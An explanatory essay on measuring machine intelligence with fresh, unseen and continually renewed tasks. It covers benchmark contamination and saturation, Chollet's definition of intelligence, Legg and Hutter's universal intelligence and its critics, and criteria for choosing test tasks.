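# Measuring machine intelligence with fresh, unseen and continuously renewed tasks

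## Why fixed tests wear out and what renewing them means

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, faults in real software or levels of a video game, and the rule turns a system's answers into a number, usually the share of tasks solved. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) counted benchmarks among the major drivers of progress in AI because every team faces the same test set, anyone can repeat the measurement, and repeating it costs little. These advantages come from keeping the tasks fixed. But fixed tasks wear out, because developers spend years improving their systems against them while copies of the tasks spread across the websites from which those developers collect training data.

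### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence in a model's training data of test tasks, their answers or close variants. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem gives a model the code of an open-source Python program and a description of a fault in it, and the model must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. The programs, fault reports and original human repairs are all public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, trying different prompts over 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the human repair or details of the problem text word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only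 its identification code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. The audit shows that some problems had leaked into all three models, but it does not measure how much the leaks raised their scores.

Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises from 2021, has reached it: the top systems have nearly identical scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on the condition. They take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark and divide the gap between the first and the fifth by the statistical error one would expect in that gap:

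R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

The index S runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error, SE. SE shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but the formula uses the square root of that number so that a few very large benchmarks do not distort the comparison. For example, if a test has 400 tasks, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, the effective size is 20. The error in the gap is then about 10 percentage points and S is 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. If the formula used all 400 tasks, the error would be 2.3 points and S would be 0.05.

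Under the square-root version of the formula, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count is tentative, because fewer than one in five benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five, when the formula uses the full number of tasks. However, the ranking from least to most saturated barely changes, and it supports the more useful findings that older benchmarks and smaller ones tend to be more saturated. The saturation rate is 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. This age trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own, but 43% is a striking rate for the newest tests.

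Saturation can also be good news, because scores near the ceiling of a valid test may mean that the systems have mastered the task. But long practice on the test's format can produce the same scores.

Keeping the questions secret may not prevent this. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their sixty were private, too few to settle the matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple way around secrecy on Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the foundation maintains. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scoring uses puzzles that the foundation never publishes. To get around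 this, a developer has a model write and solve new puzzles in the same format, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, most of the secret ones will be similar to some that the model has practiced.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or by design. Its evidence is a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is ARC's color code, and the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This proves that the model was familiar with ARC data, but not that mass practice produced its score.

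### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Fixed tests also raise a more basic question about what a score on a known task is evidence of. Chollet argued that skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have used general abilities to learn it. This inference fails for machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using knowledge that its engineers had built in and a great deal of search, and its methods carried over only to similar board games.

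Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with training data. He illustrated the less obvious case, training data, with a deliberately crude learner, a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. The table can generalize only slightly, and adding data does not improve that ability. Yet if the data never run out, as with a video game that a machine can play day and night, the table will reach any desired level of skill. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play and it beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win.

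Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it did not know before. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. The formal version also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system has practiced. Comparisons make sense only between systems that can learn the same range of tasks and start from similar knowledge, which is why ARC is meant to require only what small children grasp, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

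This definition can be useful even to people who don't accept it as the one true meaning of intelligence. Chollet granted that measuring skill alone is right when skill is all one wants, and a company that needs its software repaired may not care how a model learned to do it. A stronger objection is that the tests built on this broad definition are narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. That seems a fair criticism of ARC, and Chollet anticipated it in 2019, when he conceded that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. The criticism applies less to the definition, which doesn't mention grids and, if anything, calls for a wider range of tasks than any single format can offer.

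### Tasks that the developers did not foresee

Machine-learning researchers usually test generalization by training a system on some of their data and scoring it on the rest. Chollet called the ability this measures system-centric generalization, because the test examples need to be new only to the system. Developer-aware generalization is a stricter standard that requires handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. It treats the developers as part of the system under test.

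An early program shows why the developers matter when interpreting a machine's score on an intelligence test. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Evans had worked out a general method for solving the puzzles and put it into code, so any intelligence the scores reflected was largely the programmer's. A modern developer who writes thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark does something similar with training data.

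Under this stricter standard, success on a task no longer demonstrates developer-aware generalization once developers have seen the task or learned enough about it to prepare for it. Chollet therefore concluded that a benchmark of this sort needs "a constant supply of substantially new tasks". That supply is hard to maintain because writing tasks by hand is slow and one group of authors may keep returning to the same ideas.

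Others had made related demands before. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argued in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that a general system must cope with tasks its designers did not foresee, so evaluators should track how fast it learns, what it retains, and how far old knowledge helps with a new task. Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory asked in *CommAI* (2017) for machines that can master "a continuous flow of new tasks". They wanted the amount of data needed for each new task to be a central part of the score, with no separate training and test phases. They also released sample tasks in which a program describes a letter pattern in simplified English, such as "AB or CD". The learner must either judge whether a string fits the pattern or produce one that does, and the program then reports whether the answer was right.

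### New instances, new kinds and recent tasks

The CommAI samples show how ambiguous the word "new" is. The letters change from one exercise to the next, so a learner will rarely meet the same pattern twice. But Baroni and colleagues classed an exercise on the pattern AB and another on LK as two instances of one task. They also distinguished learning across tasks from the more limited case of learning a new category within a task, as when an image classifier learns to recognize an unfamiliar object from a few pictures.

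A program can easily generate unlimited new instances of a known kind of task. A system that has only memorized answers will fail on them, but one that has practiced on many similar instances can still do well. Chollet's examples were CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game benchmarks that test systems on levels they have not played. Developers also have the program that generates the levels, so they can train a system on as many as they want and densely cover the range of possible levels before the test.

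A new kind of task changes what a solver has to work out. Chollet's criterion for a new variant of a game is that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly should no longer be the best player of the variant. Someone who trained a system on Dota 2 might measure how quickly it learns League of Legends, a different game in the same genre, provided that the developers did not know in advance which game would be used. A rearranged map would probably be only a new instance of the same task. Some cases will be borderline, and the criterion is hard to apply to tasks more complicated than games.

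Recent tasks are those written after developers collected a model's training data. Recency protects against contamination only until developers collect data for the next model, and it does not ensure that a task is of a new kind. Fixing a bug reported this morning in a popular program, for example, may require the same skills that models have practiced on thousands of older bugs.

A newer test of a familiar kind can settle little, as the successor to SWE-bench Verified shows. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same basic format but longer and more realistic problems. The company had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, having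 found about 30% of the problems faulty. Much of the rise may well be real progress in programming, but the scores don't measure how the same models would do on a kind of job nobody had prepared them for.

New kinds of task wear out too. The games of ARC-AGI-3 drop a player into an unfamiliar world without instructions, and in March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on them. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup. Fully renewing a test therefore means repeatedly introducing new kinds of task. Fresh instances and recent material are still worth having, because they cost much less to produce and prevent simple recall.

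### From a range of tasks to a result

Test designers first choose a task space, which is the range of possible tasks and the chance of drawing each one for the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation chose turn-based games shown to players as a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. This choice comes first because later care cannot make up for a poor one. If the space is narrow enough to cover through mass practice, keeping the test tasks secret will not protect the test.

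Each task should be unseen, meaning that neither the model nor its developers have encountered it or a close variant, and irreducible, meaning that it can't be solved by a shortcut or by recalling the solution to a known task. The set should be varied, so that its tasks require different abilities. Tasks should also be interesting, with a structure that can be learned and that people would find worth learning. Random noise, for example, is always new but has no such structure.

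Programs and language models can generate new tasks in bulk. People can also adapt tasks from games, commission them from experts or take them from current events. The foundation set up its own game studio, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the studio's output was highest when each developer worked on three or four games at once, at different stages.

New tasks are then checked, since they may be broken, trivial or impossible. The studio's games went through a review of the written concept, a prototype tested by colleagues, and trials with outside players. Automated runs of up to a million random moves tested for crashes and for levels that a player could win by luck. Tasks that pass must be hidden from developers until the test, and usually afterwards too if they will be reused.

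Scoring is harder with renewed tasks than with a fixed benchmark, because a model that scores 60% on this month's tasks is not necessarily better than one that scored 50% on last month's. Evaluators need a common yardstick, such as how well people do on the same tasks. They then have to decide how far success on the sampled tasks supports a claim about tasks that were not sampled.

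## Choosing the range of tasks to draw from

The widest proposed task space contains every task that a computer could run. Narrower ones contain only games that a formal language can describe, games that people would enjoy, puzzles that require no more knowledge than infants have, or games whose rules the player first learns when play begins. One recurring worry is that a very wide range may consist mostly of noise that nobody cares about. Another is that tasks chosen to suit people may measure how closely a machine resembles them rather than how intelligent it is.

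### Every environment a computer can run

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they modelled every task as an exchange between an agent, such as a person or a program, and an environment. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The agent isn't told the goal and has to discover what earns reward, as a dog learns a trick from treats, so the same setup works for people, animals and machines.

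An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over all environments that a computer can simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them.

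K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most irregular strings of that length can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with ten more bits of complexity than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. Going from no reward to full reward in the more complex environment therefore raises an agent's score only about as much as gaining a thousandth of the full reward in the simpler one.

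Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for their definition.

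The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that only records which action tends to bring reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

### Why nobody can run the full test

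No program can compute K for every environment, because confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter knew this and offered their measure as a definition that later tests might approximate. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although mathematicians can check for only some regularities in practice.

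A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The theory fixes the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but an environment's weight halves with each extra bit of K, so a 20-bit imitating program can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that switching machines could change how agents rank, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

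Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this effect can be. They considered an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. A legitimate choice of weights can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move alone. A similar construction can bring any strategy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". They acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding such machines. One could require the chosen machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

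Even with an ordinary reference machine, most of the weight falls on very few tasks. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments would account for about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in them has almost no effect on its score. This is a serious defect in a test meant to resist preparation, because a developer could work out good play for a handful of tiny environments, store the answers in a table and get most of the available score.

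### A test that adapts and can stop at any moment

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to turn the definition into a test that could be given to an ape, a child or an unknown program. They replaced K with a computable measure, the program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time within a set number of rounds. Slow environments therefore count as complex, and the player is unlikely to wait hours for a reply.

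They also filtered out environments that cannot separate good players from bad ones, such as those that give the same reward whatever the player does. At every point in an acceptable environment, the player must be able to change its total reward through its next few actions. Some positions in checkers fail this condition because every move loses, though a tester could fix the game by giving more points for losing later. Rewards run from −1 to +1, and random play must average zero. In one example, the player sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. The button for the white ball's cell gives +1, the one for the black ball's cell gives −1 and the third gives 0, so pressing at random averages zero.

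The anytime intelligence test then adjusts to the player. It begins with an environment of complexity 1 and allows one microsecond of play. After each environment, the program raises or lowers the complexity by a fraction equal to half the average reward, so a player who averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves to 10 and one who averages −0.5 drops to 6. The time allowed grows by half at every step, whatever the result. The first 34 environments take about two seconds in total and the next one lasts about a second, so even a slow player soon has time to act. No environment is repeated. The tester can stop whenever time runs out and use the average reward so far as the score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

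Tying the change in complexity to the reward also stops a player from collecting high rewards in easy environments, losing narrowly to get sent back to them, and repeating. A large step down in complexity requires a large loss, which counts in the average.

The design deals with the infinite sum and most of the useless environments, but its scoring rule seems weak. The score is the average reward, and the level of complexity a player reached is treated only as extra information. A player who does moderately well in hard environments could therefore score about the same as one who does moderately well in easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also left open how long a reliable test of a person or an ape would take. The filters ensure that actions matter, but not that an environment resembles a task a person would want done.

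### Sampling from a language of games

Another way to reduce the noise is to choose a language in which random text is likely to describe something worth playing. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, pointed out that a general programming language is a poor choice, because hardly any of its valid programs would be games in a meaningful sense. A game description language instead has terms for things like boards, pieces, legal moves and scores, and a program called an interpreter turns each valid text into a playable game.

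Their proposed test draws games at random from such a language. More complex games are less likely to be drawn, and they define a game's complexity as the length of its description plus the logarithm of the time needed to run it. Testers can calculate this for any game because the formula uses the description they have, not the shortest possible one. The player can practice without being scored and chooses when to start the scored rounds, but it cannot go back to practicing afterward. Its score for a game is its average over the scored rounds, and its overall score is the unweighted average across games, because the random draw already favors simple ones. This test can also stop at any time, with more games giving a better estimate.

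The language used to describe the games determines which games are common. Tic-tac-toe takes six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games, and two pages in the language of Stanford University's general game playing competition, so games like it are much more likely to come up in a test that uses Ludi. The language in effect serves as the reference machine. But a game description language is easier to argue about than an abstract computer, because critics can draw a hundred games from it and look at them.

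Schaul and colleagues anticipated the complaint that most randomly drawn games would still be meaningless. They replied that every player will fail the impossible games and every minimally intelligent one will solve the trivial games, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games that remain. This is right in principle, but it can require a lot of testing. If one game in a hundred separates strong players from weak ones, a tester who runs a thousand games learns something from about ten. Games of pure luck are worse because they add random differences to the scores. Schaul and colleagues also suggested testing games for playability before using them, which seems more practical.

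Schaul and colleagues also defended the extra weight on simple games. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had criticized universal intelligence because a genius who is clumsy at simple things would score badly. Schaul and colleagues thought that result was reasonable, since one can doubt the general intelligence of a mathematician who can't tie shoelaces. They added that complex games are so numerous that their combined weight is substantial. That is true only in a language where the number of valid games grows with length almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks.

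### Games that people would make and enjoy

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing tasks from the "Multiverse of Human Games", which is all the games that people could design for people and that at least some people could learn and enjoy, including games nobody has invented yet. The chance of drawing a game depends on how likely people are to create and spread it, so the sampling makes use of the filtering people already do when they decide what to design, play and recommend. A universal distribution would put most of its weight on games that nobody would ever build. Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the paper, had earlier worked on the anytime test, which uses a much wider space.

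The complaint about noise is weak here, because the space excludes by definition any game that nobody could learn or enjoy. Ying and colleagues justify the breadth of the space by arguing that people and other animals play to prepare for a changing world, and that human cultures have built planning, navigation and social maneuvering into games that they hand down over generations. If they are right, a machine that could learn any such game as well as a person with the same amount of practice would need most of the abilities that people need in life.

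That is a good reason to expect games to exercise many abilities, but it doesn't show that they cover each one in proportion to its importance. People choose games partly because they are fun. Someone could make a game of checking a long contract for errors, but few people would play it, so a test drawn from this space would rarely include it.

The most widespread games are the most likely to come up, but they probably also appear most often in training data, which conflicts with the need for unseen tasks. Ying and colleagues list contamination among the obstacles to using existing games directly, and their AI GameStore system builds adapted versions instead. Its first 100 games are mostly casual digital ones, a small part of the range they describe.

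### Limiting what the player must already know

ARC's designers limit the knowledge their puzzles require to core knowledge, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes as mental building blocks that people have at birth or acquire very early with little instruction. The idea comes from a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Core knowledge excludes language and anything else specific to a particular culture.

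ARC Prize gives two reasons for restricting the knowledge its puzzles require. A puzzle written in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and machines without extensive training on text, however good they were at solving new problems. The restriction also makes it fairer to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, since neither should need specialist knowledge to solve a puzzle.

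Restricting ARC's puzzles to core knowledge answers the complaint about noise in a different way, because each puzzle has a rule that a person can find without special training. But it doesn't limit what the solver already knows. Current language models have read vast amounts of text and in some cases have seen ARC data, so a puzzle without words doesn't put them on an equal footing with a child. A test confined to core knowledge also leaves out abilities that matter, since much of what people do with their intelligence involves language and institutions.

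Language is central to the Gardner test, a proposal in Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*. The test is named after Martin Gardner, who wrote in the magazine about variants of familiar games, such as tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses. The tester reveals the rules of a strategy game only when play begins. The machine must then play without human help, and it fails if it breaks a single rule.

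The proposal extends general game playing, a field in which programs compete at games whose rules they receive at the start in a formal language. A page of such rules can describe a game with thousands of possible states, according to IEEE Spectrum. The Gardner test would give the rules in plain English. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses plain English, for games that a language model invents. Players who receive the rules can plan from the first move, so the test measures understanding and reasoning more than discovery. Schaul and colleagues had criticized the Stanford competition for this reason. They wanted players to learn how a game works by playing it, as players must in ARC-AGI-3.

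A game revealed only at the start of play may still be familiar to a model. The proposal suggests beginning with Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, and a model's training data may include a good deal about all three. Gardner's stranger variants are better candidates, and newly written rules would be better still. Even with an unlimited choice of rules, somebody has to select the games worth playing, because most random combinations of rules would make dull or broken games.

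Failing a player for one illegal move is harsh, but it suits the proposal's purpose. Scientific American discusses uses such as military rules of engagement and programmable money, where one misapplied rule could be disastrous. For comparing intelligence, though, reporting illegal moves and quality of play separately would be more informative, because a model that plays brilliantly but makes one illegal move is quite different from one that never understood the game.

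### Intelligence or likeness to people

Human games, core knowledge and rules in English all use people as the reference point. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes how people judging which species is the most successful can bias the answer, because they tend to pick criteria on which humans do best, such as technology and cultural complexity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds a similar fault in defining intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure, which has served psychology well but fails as a universal definition, especially for subjects that aren't human. A test made of human games might likewise underrate a machine that masters unfamiliar kinds of environment but does badly on tasks designed for human eyes and tastes. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score below some learning algorithms on universal intelligence, because much of the human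 brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

One reply is to claim only to measure human-like general intelligence, as Ying and colleagues do, and comparison with people is central to that. ARC Prize goes further and calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence". That is a fair reason to start from people, but it doesn't show that the tasks people find easy best reveal intelligence in other things. Core knowledge may also be less specific to humans than it sounds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that, according to the theory's supporters, these mental systems appear in infants before language and even in other animals.

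The strongest reply is that the wider spaces aren't neutral either. *Universal Intelligence* describes its measure as "in no way anthropocentric", but a person has to choose the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can put almost any agent at the top. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) adds that a weighted sum assumes all environments can be compared on one scale. An average over human games makes the same assumption, but it is easier to defend there because testers can express each result relative to human performance.

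Every range of tasks reflects somebody's choices, so it makes sense to pick one that fits the claim the test is meant to support. Human games suit a claim about coping with a world people have built, while the filtered environments of the anytime test are better suited to comparing a program with an ape. Testers can also use both. If a model ranks far higher on human games than on the filtered environments, its familiarity with human culture may explain part of the difference.

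## Setting the requirements: unseen, irreducible, varied and interesting

Even a well-chosen range of tasks contains many that would make poor tests. A test of human games, for example, could include one that models have been trained on for years, or fifty versions of the same game. Designers therefore need criteria for choosing tasks. Each task should be unseen, irreducible and interesting, and the set as a whole should be varied.

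Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar list for "novel games" in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. The games should have new structures, be intuitive for ordinary people to learn, and together require many kinds of understanding. Hidden rules, unfamiliar objects and goals that change during play can make a structure new. The four requirements in this section are somewhat stricter, because the novel games list has no separate condition against shortcuts, and a game that people can learn may still be dull.

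### Unseen

To call a task unseen, a tester has to decide how close a known task may be before it counts as a variant.

Test examples are usually split off from the same body of data as the training examples, so some will closely resemble training ones. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, think this is too low a standard for general-purpose models. They propose novelty-based generalization, which means doing well on problems that the system never encountered in training or development. They picture a small ring around every known example and accept a test task only if it lies outside all the rings. They don't specify how to measure distance or how wide the rings should be, so the proposal is not yet a full procedure.

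Chollet had already defined a more exact quantity in 2019, called generalization difficulty. It compares two programs. P is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material, and S is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the share of S that someone would still have to supply if they already had P:

GD = K(S | P) / K(S)

K(S) is again Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs S, and K(S | P) is that length when the program can take P as input. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long without P but only 50 bits with it, the difficulty is 0.05 and the test mostly repeats the practice. If P doesn't shorten the program at all, the difficulty is 1.

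Chollet gave a small example of how practice can mislead. The practice material is two points on a line, −0.75 labeled false and 0.15 labeled true. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if positive", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The test is difficult because the shortest solution to the practice material discards information that the test requires.

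The developer-aware version of the formula also takes into account what the system contained before practice began:

GD = K(S | P, A) / K(S)

A is the system in its initial state, including any knowledge its developers built in. For a language model, that includes whatever it retains from its earlier training. A puzzle can look nothing like the practice examples and still have a difficulty near 0, because its solution was in that earlier training data.

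This seems to be the right thing to measure, but nobody can compute it, for the same reason that nobody can compute universal intelligence. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, replaced it with something a computer can calculate. Their tasks are small automation jobs, such as searching Google and saving the results to a file. The solution to each job is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, in which each box carries out one step. To compare two solutions, a program finds the largest arrangement of boxes and wires that they share, then calculates a distance:

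Δ = 1 − m² / (a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of boxes in the two diagrams and m is the number of matching boxes, with partial credit where some settings differ. For example, two four-box diagrams that share three identical boxes are 1 − 9/16 ≈ 0.44 apart. The distance of a new task from the training set, written Ω, is its distance from the nearest training solution, so the width of the rings can be measured.

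The distances look sensible. Solutions to the same kind of job are at most 0.15 apart on average. A plain Google search is 0.30 from a search that saves its results, and 0.99 from an automatic reply on the messaging service Telegram.

The g-index, the team's overall score, is less convincing. It rises with accuracy and falls with the amount of training examples and computing used, and it gives each test task a weight of exp(10Ω). That weight is about 20 at a distance Ω of 0.30 and about 20,000 at 0.99. The team chose the constants to suit trends in its own experiments. The formula also defeats much of the purpose of the weighting because it adds up the weights for every group of training tasks separately, so a test task that nearly repeats one group still gets a huge weight from the groups it doesn't resemble.

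In the team's trials, the smallest of four language models, a version of GPT-2, had the highest g-index. It matched the reference solutions almost as well as the most accurate model (0.70 against 0.71), with half the training examples and about 2% of the computing. But the test tasks were close to repeats of the training tasks, with an average distance of only 0.09 from the training set. The team also measured distance only from the examples it had used itself, and treated what GPT-2 had already learned from web text as a small constant.

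Testers of current models face the same gap on a larger scale, because developers keep most of their training data secret. Testers can measure a task's distance only from the tasks they know about. Adding more known tasks to the comparison can reveal a closer match but can never increase the distance to the closest one, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true distance. Testers can therefore show that a task is too familiar, but not that it is unfamiliar enough. Sculley and colleagues call this extra burden novelty assurance. Every major language model they tried contained detailed information about standard test datasets from Kaggle, the competition platform where they worked.

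In practice, the best evidence is probably who wrote the task, when, and what they adapted it from. Searching for near matches and questioning models about the task, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, can catch some failures. A past paper from a professional qualification exam fails this requirement even if nobody finds that exact paper in the training data, because a model has probably read many like it.

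### Irreducible

A task is reducible if the solver can take a shortcut or recall the solution to a known task, and these two possibilities need different tests.

Shortcuts often come from the way people prepare the data. In one Kaggle competition, entrants had to find simulated alien signals in recordings from radio telescopes. The organizers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, and entrants found they could predict the answers from the files' time stamps. A subtler flaw was that the code that made the fake signals used less precise numbers than the real background data. This changed the recordings' averages slightly, but enough to distinguish recordings with a signal from those without. Although the organizers were careful, a solver could have topped the ranking without learning anything about radio signals.

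A tester who suspects a shortcut can give the solver only the suspicious feature and see whether it still beats chance, or scramble that feature and see whether the score collapses. ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* describes a game-playing agent that did well on levels in a fixed order but failed when the order changed, so it had evidently learned the sequence more than the game. Both tests catch only the shortcuts that somebody thinks of. For a more general check, the tester can question the solver about the rules after it has won, as Ying and colleagues suggest for probing what a model has understood about a novel game. A player that won by accident or by a trick probably won't be able to predict how the objects behave in a new situation.

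A known task in disguise is harder to spot. *The Classification of Magic SET Squares* (2020) describes a card game that is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, although its rules involve no grid. Nine cards carry the numbers 1 to 9, two players take turns picking one, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the cards are laid out with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three cards do.

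One way to test whether a game is another game in disguise is to write their moves side by side. *A Math Circle in Third Grade* (2026) describes nine-year-olds who had played Nim, in which players take pebbles from piles, and a board game in which they moved left or up. When asked which earlier game the board game resembled, the children didn't know. The teachers then wrote each move in one game next to the matching move in the other. The children saw that the position on the board recorded the sizes of two piles, and they used the same winning strategy. If every position and move in one game has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the wins correspond too, a player who has mastered one game only needs to translate its moves to play the other. A program can check this completely for small games, but for large ones somebody usually has to guess the correspondence first.

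The children's difficulty also shows that seeing through a disguise takes some ability, so a designer could reasonably include disguised tasks to test whether a model recognizes that two problems are the same. But success on these tasks is poor evidence that the model can learn a new game, and a model that has read about this particular disguise can recall the equivalence instead of working it out.

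Irreducibility has an older technical meaning that is only partly useful here. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run every step. Some simple rules for repeatedly recoloring a row of black and white cells appear to be irreducible in this sense. Predicting the color of one cell after a million steps would then have no shortcut, but it would mostly test patience and accuracy. A test task should block shortcuts that let the solver avoid learning, but the structure the solver learns should make the task easier. That can't happen if the only method is to run every step.

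### Varied

A varied set needs tasks that call on different abilities, not just tasks that differ in surface detail, but surface differences are much easier to measure. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, built a system that invents practice tasks for a simulated robot. To measure how diverse the tasks were, they used a language model to convert each task's description and code into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. They then reduced the lists to points on a plane, laid a grid over it and counted the squares that contained at least one task.

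This method is quick and works for tasks of any kind, but it compares only text. Faldor and colleagues note that kicking a ball into a moving target and steering the ball around it could share one simulated world. The two tasks would have nearly the same code but opposite goals, so the method could wrongly treat them as similar. Treating similar tasks as different is a more serious error for a test, because one puzzle retold with a thousand themes could fill many squares.

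*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that works through an endless series of new mazes while its memory grows. The system could score well on measures of novelty and still be limited to mazes, so even ten thousand different-looking mazes would fail the requirement. Counting newly learned tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the system may struggle with each new maze at first, and learning to solve it would then add to the count.

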